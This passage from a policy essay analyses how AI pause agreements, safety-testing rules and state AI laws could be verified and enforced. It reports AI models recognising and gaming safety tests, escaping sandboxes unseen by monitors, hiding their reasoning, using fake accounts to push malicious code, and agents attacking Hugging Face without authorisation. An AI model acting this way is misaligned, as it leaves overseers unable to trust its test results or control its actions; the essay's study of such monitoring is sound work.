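In the second row, a secret head start brings an advantage that neither state could get from a pause or an open race, such as permanent dominance. The threshold rises to 83%, but the states gain no more from the pause than before, so they won't pay for better monitoring. If a breakout is worth more than about 3.9, the pause can't hold even on the first day at the original cost.

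In the third row, control over AI is worth ten times as much in every outcome. The states also lose more if a race ends in catastrophe. They therefore gain more from the pause and would pay for a detection probability of up to 95%. The threshold also rises, but with these risks of catastrophe it can't exceed 70%, however valuable control becomes.

High stakes therefore don't necessarily make a pause impossible. The third row also shows that assurance is expensive in the original example because of the ratio between monitoring costs and the stakes, and Gan had no data for either. If the earlier estimates of Plan A's hardware costs are roughly right, assurance may be much cheaper than in the example.

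### Would a state really restart the race?

The threat to resume development deters cheating only if the state would carry it out. In the example it would, because restarting is worth 1.0 to the state and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. But if the risk of catastrophe in a race were above about 53% instead of 40%, and nothing else changed, a state that discovered a breakout would do better to let its rival win. The rival could predict this, so detection wouldn't deter the rival from cheating.

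A dangerous race therefore makes a pause more valuable but the threat behind it less credible. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and at first no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the risk enough to make the threat credible, and the pause can hold until month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the states gain so little from the pause that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

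A state could look for a less dangerous response than a race, such as sanctions or sabotage. The model doesn't include these, and each would need its own calculation of the harm to the violator and to the state that responds.

In the model, the leader also loses once the follower passes it during the pause, which may be too pessimistic. In the calibration, a follower that started cheating on the first day would overtake the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because it does research much faster after it restarts. The follower's breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example in a military or cyber operation.

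### False alarms and secrets

In the model, every finding of a violation is true. If a complying state instead faced a 10% chance within the response window that a false finding would restart the race, complying would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the deterrence threshold would rise from 32% to about 39%. The states would also have less reason to pay for monitoring, because the pause could collapse even if both complied.

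Misleading intelligence has already come close to causing a confrontation. According to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), the United States nearly intercepted a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 because an AI-assisted report had falsely suggested that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. Two sources said military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely.

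Gan also counts only the resources used for monitoring, not the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. As Coe and Vaynman argue, such secrets can be the main obstacle to arms control. If each state lost secrets worth 0.5 through inspections, it would be willing to spend at most 1.0 on the monitoring itself. That would still be enough for a 36% detection probability at the start, but the pause would stop being worthwhile just before month 6. If the lost secrets were worth more than about 0.64 to each state, the pause could never begin.

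Some of the omissions make the model too pessimistic. It treats each round of decisions separately, but states that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more to lose by cheating. Better verification technology would also lower the cost of monitoring over time, and might do so faster than the window shrinks.

### Can rivals observe AI progress at all?

A more basic objection is that no realistic amount of spending would let rivals observe enough of each other's AI work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises this objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, states watch each other's AI projects and sabotage any that might soon give one side dominance.

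AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that they could do this well. Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can achieve the same results with less hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior US policymakers said they were surprised. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to recognize and act on it. The agencies have to divide their resources among many laboratories at many sites. And a state that spies on a rival's research can use what it learns to speed up its own.

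A pause with inspections avoids part of this problem. Under MAIM, a government has to judge how close its rival is to a dangerous capability, while under a pause inspectors only have to find out whether banned work is happening. They would also have declarations to check and some right of access, instead of relying on spies. A false finding would probably be less dangerous too, because the government that believed it would resume development rather than attack a data center.

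But better algorithms would let a violator use fewer chips, and the calculations for small hidden sites showed that this makes a secret project much harder to find. Faster progress would also leave less time to respond. The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause between states that already have AI capable enough to do much of the secret research.

### What the United States and China have discussed

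Proposals for a pause go much further than anything the United States and China have agreed to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other. The research ban would address progress in algorithms, which limits on hardware miss. But it would be harder to check than those limits, since a few researchers can develop an idea without a large data center.

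Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper from the Safe AI Forum, start with what the two countries could practically verify and examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. An inspector could test the claim that "this data center did no training above a given size in March," for instance, but "neither side will build dangerous AI" is too vague to test. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and find that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Such work could lower the cost of monitoring, which in Gan's model has one of the largest effects on how long a pause can last.

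The two governments have begun with a much more modest step. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that within a week, both sides had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. By mid-November, they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

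The channel would do little to reveal a secret breakout, because a state hiding a project has no reason to send a notification about it. The channel could still help with false alarms, because a government that sees something suspicious could ask about it before reacting. In a pause, it might also save time after a real violation is found, if officials on both sides already knew whom to call and what evidence to exchange.

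The dialogue could also help prepare for verification. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use it to develop verification measures with China and guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and security could derail the talks.

A pause has little political support in Washington for now. In November, President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). After the two leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That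 commitment would be even harder to verify than a pause, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

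## Safety tests and deployment rules for AI developers

Limits on compute don't restrict what developers do with models built below the limit, so an agreement may also require developers to test those models for dangerous abilities and to withhold or restrict any that fail. These rules are harder to check than chip counts because a company can falsify test results or change a model's safeguards without moving any hardware.

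A testing rule can fail in three ways:

- The developer doesn't run a required test.
- The developer runs the test but misreports the result.
- The developer reports the result honestly, but the model behaves differently in the test than it does in real use.

Penalties can deter a developer from skipping a test or lying about it. They help much less with a model that recognizes tests, because an honest developer may not know that it does.

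### Skipped tests and false results

A test uses chips for hours or days and produces transcripts of what the model did, so a skipped test leaves a gap in the records. If a rule requires 40 tests and a developer skips four, an inspector who asks for the records of ten tests at random has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the skipped tests. If the developer skips only one, the chance is 25%. Asking for all 40 sets of records takes little more work, so the main difficulty is telling whether they are genuine. A developer could have another model write fake transcripts, but the fakes would have to match the data center's own logs.

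Inspectors can catch a misreported result by repeating the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. The inspectors make 50 attempts of their own and treat ten or more successes as suspicious. They would get a suspicious result 96% of the time if the true rate were 30%, but only about 2.5% of the time if the report were accurate. If they accuse the developer only after two suspicious repeats in a row, they still catch 92% of lies that large, and false alarms fall to about one in 1,600. Small lies are much harder to catch. If the true rate were 12%, a single repeat would look suspicious only 7% of the time.

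A developer can also mislead by making little effort to find what a model can do, even if it runs every test and reports every result truthfully. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, a single attempt will probably miss the ability, but 100 attempts have an 87% chance of revealing it. Better tools or instructions can also raise the success rate. A testing rule therefore has to specify how much effort the tester must make, or let someone else do the testing.

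### Models that recognize tests

AI models can learn to recognize safety tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize an emissions test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

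A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic checked whether its model acted on it, using tools that read some of the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, these states linked the suspicion to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The 43% could include trivial changes as well as serious ones. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

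More tests of the same kind add little if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1% of realistic situations, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching the dangerous behavior. If it suspects 96% of tests, only 12 of those 300 are informative, and the chance falls to about 11%. Getting back to 95% would take about 7,500 tests.

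That would be expensive but possible. However, the calculation assumes that suspicion arises at random, and it more likely depends on the test's content. A scenario in which the model finds an unguarded password and a reason to use it may seem too convenient. The 4% of cases that raised no suspicion could be those that offered little opportunity to misbehave. If the model recognizes every test that offers a real opportunity, a million such tests would reveal no misbehavior. This is the problem of checks that fail together, and it is hard to measure because testers don't know which scenarios were unconvincing.

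Models may also behave worse when they think a situation isn't real. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

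Bad test results are more informative than good ones. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in replays of the incident, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have realized they were being tested.

New kinds of tests would help more than additional tests of the same kind. Testers can replay tasks from real users, or try to suppress a model's internal signs that it suspects a test and see whether its behavior changes. Developers can also monitor what models do in real use, much as researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

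But monitoring has become less reliable as well. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on these findings, describes two of the experiments:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems of about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would miss such thinking.
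- AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while another program watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The tested version also lacked the model's usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

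Testers' counts of misbehavior may also be too low. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to find models that cheat on its tests, for example by looking for the answers. AISI checked the monitor against cases that staff had found by hand, and treats the resulting count as a minimum.

### What outsiders can see of deployment

Anyone can see when a model was publicly released and whether the company published a safety report with it, and users can tell roughly which requests it refuses. If a rule forbids a company from releasing a model before publishing a certain document, the public will almost certainly notice a violation, even without inspectors.

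Outsiders can't see what a company does with a model before release. Its staff may use the model for months to write code or do research, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) left OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If the agents had done something that no victim could report, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

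A company's search of its own records can miss incidents that come to light when it prepares for an outside review. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

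Changes to a model after release are only partly verifiable. Users can send it the same questions every week and notice when its answers change. Outside testers would probably find out within days if a company switched off a safeguard for everyone, but they would see nothing unusual in their own accounts if it did so for only one large customer.

### A promise without a stated check

The November 2026 agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi on military AI concerns a kind of deployment that outsiders can hardly observe. AsiaOne reports that Bessent described it once as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and once as covering any "major military operation". The Chinese account is vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions. According to China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should ensure that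 AI always remains under human control.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. They would first have to decide what counts as a major operation and as human involvement. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a program's advice is involved but may not be deciding much. To check compliance, each side would need to see the other's command systems, which militaries are especially reluctant to show a rival.

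The detection probability in the earlier formulas is close to zero here, so the risk of being caught doesn't deter violations. The promise may hold anyway, because generals have their own reasons not to hand major decisions to a program. But a promise that matches what both sides already prefer gives little reassurance about a crisis in which one of them comes to prefer speed. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and ThePrint reported at the time that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

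### Reporting duties, audits and fines

US states have gone further than the two governments, by making some of these duties enforceable. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply mainly to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. These companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
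- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model they make available to others
- send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents
- make no materially false statements about these risks or about following their framework.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit rules from 2028 |
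| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines. The California and Illinois laws also protect some employees who report violations.

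Under State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company "deploys" a model only by making it available to someone else, so purely internal use doesn't require a public report. Lawmakers considered making companies publish their assessments of internal use but settled for confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that injured nobody and did less damage than that would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls and this had materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore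 have fallen outside the reporting duty.

Companies write their own safety frameworks, and SB 53 lets California fine them for not following them. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to "test as appropriate" is harder to break and harder to check than a promise to run 40 specific tests before every release.

The Illinois audit could reveal violations that a company leaves out of its own reports. According to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor, the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. The auditor must state whether the company substantially complied and identify any material deviations. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. But the company hires the auditor, and the experiment in Gujarat showed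 that this can badly distort reports. The law requires the auditor to describe its procedures for handling conflicts of interest, which is a much weaker safeguard than having someone else choose and pay the auditor.

### Enforcement so far

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could notice this without access to the company because anyone can check whether a document that should be public has been published.

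By then, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

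Four nonprofits had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that, after the Hugging Face attack, several of these companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other cases in which models had acted without human control.

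These lawsuits suggest that older, broader laws may at first matter more than the new AI laws. They followed an attack that was already public, so they are weak evidence that a state would discover a hidden violation.

### What a developer stands to lose

Suppose a company gains $10 million by releasing a model before finishing a required test. A first fine of at most $1 million can't deter this even if detection is certain, because the company would still come out at least $9 million ahead. In New York or Illinois, its fines would reach $10 million only after it paid the maximum for four violations.

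Earlier versions of these laws allowed larger fines. SB 53 once had a maximum fine of $10 million. Before lawmakers amended New York's act, its fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports. An earlier California bill capped fines at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing power cost $500 million, a first fine could have reached $50 million, and a 20% chance of paying it would have deterred a violation worth $10 million to the developer.

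Under the current laws, most of the deterrent has to come from other losses. A court could order the company to stop selling a model, or customers could leave. These examples assume that the company keeps the $10 million:

| What the company loses if caught | Total loss | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum first fine | $1 million | None (violating always pays) |
| The fine and 2% of annual revenue, for a company with $500 million in revenue | $11 million | 91% |
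| The fine and 30 days of revenue, for the same company | $42 million | 24% |
| The fine and 2% of annual revenue, for a company with $20 billion in revenue | $401 million | 2.5% |

The last row may understate the threshold, because a larger company would probably also gain more from an early release. If its gain were $400 million instead of $10 million, the threshold would be nearly 100%.

It is also unclear how many customers would leave. A company whose model had attacked somebody might lose a lot of business, but few customers would probably cancel a contract over a missing risk assessment. As with the safety violations that OSHA publicized, the reactions of the company's staff may matter more, since AI researchers can easily find other jobs.

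Lawsuits under older laws could add to the losses. California's unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so a court would have to count at least 4,000 violations to reach $10 million, which is conceivable for a product with millions of users. An order to suspend risky testing could cost a leading developer much more than either fine.

### Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

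Before these laws, little except reputation held companies to their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed that they had kept eight commitments made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 52%, and the highest, for OpenAI, was 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

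These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero, even if it stays silent for security reasons. Still, outsiders can't tell such a company from one that does nothing, so its promise gives them no assurance.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The choice of criteria is debatable, but the low scores suggest that a company could fully comply with its framework and still omit much of what a careful operator in another dangerous industry would do.

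### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors could detect violations that never show up in public documents, if companies let them see enough and publish what they find. Until recently, the terms were restrictive. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed. But readers had to trust Anthropic to use these powers sparingly, because a vetoed review would never have been published.

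Anthropic changed these terms in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six METR staff would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

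Having several assessors makes it less likely that they will all miss the same thing, or that one friendly relationship will influence every report. But the agreed scope can leave some areas that no assessor examines, and a delay can matter if a company benefits quickly from a violation. The companies also chose to give these assessors access and could presumably withdraw it, so an assessor that wants to stay has some reason to be tactful.

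Six people who each read 100 transcripts a day, 250 days a year, would cover 150,000 a year, or about 0.03% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched. So they have to rely on automated searches, tips from staff and a good sense of where to look. Their main advantage over a visiting inspector is that they can notice a change in how the company uses a model as it happens.

### How much detection the two kinds of rules need

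The following figures depend on assumed gains and losses, so they are examples rather than estimates for any particular company:

| Rule | Detection probability for deterrence | Detection probability for assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Developers run the required tests and report them truthfully | 24% per model | 91% per model |
| Models have no dangerous behavior that they hide in tests | Does not apply | 91% per model |
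| Developers do not secretly use a model they have to withhold | 40% per year, or about 4% per month | 90% within three months, or about 54% per month |

**Tests.** The 24% assumes that a company gains $10 million by lying about a test and loses $42 million if caught, as in the example with 30 days of lost revenue. Inspectors who repeat tests as described earlier catch 92% of large lies, so they would have to repeat about 26% of tests, chosen at random. If the state acted on only four out of five violations the inspectors found, they would have to repeat about 32%. An audit like the one in Illinois could do these repeat tests if the auditor were independent and could run the model itself.

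Suppose an inspection is meant to give assurance to the other parties, who think there is a 10% chance that a developer lied about a given model. For a clean result to lower this to 1%, the inspectors need a 91% chance of detecting a lie if there is one, which means repeating nearly all of the tests.

The same 91% detection rate is needed if the other parties start with a 10% chance that the model hides dangerous behavior, but repeating the tests may not help here. If such a model has a chance r of recognizing all the tests and behaving well throughout, the tests can detect at most 1 − r of such models, so r has to be below 9%. Nobody has measured r. AISI's 96% gives little reason to believe that r is that low, although it isn't an estimate of r, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. If tests caught half of the models that hide dangerous behavior, other methods,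 such as monitoring real use, would have to catch about 82% of the rest to reach 91%.

A company that releases a banned model to the public will almost certainly be noticed, so any total loss larger than the gain is enough to deter it. Secret internal use is harder to deter. Suppose a company gains $100 million a year by using a model it has to withhold, and would lose $250 million if caught. Deterring it requires at least a 40% chance of detection over the year, or about 4% a month if the risk is constant. If 100 employees knew about the violation and each independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it during the year, their reports alone would give a 39% chance of detection.

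Assurance is far more demanding because of the time limit. If three months of secret use were enough to do lasting harm, for example because the model could help build a more dangerous successor, inspectors would have to find it within that time. To have a 90% chance of doing so, they would need about a 54% chance of detecting it each month. At the rate above, whistleblowers would provide only about a 12% chance over the whole three months. Even a truthful quarterly summary from the company to the state could arrive after the harm was done. Assessors who can check every day which models are running might get much closer to 90%, but nobody has yet tested how often they would notice a model that the company was trying to hide.
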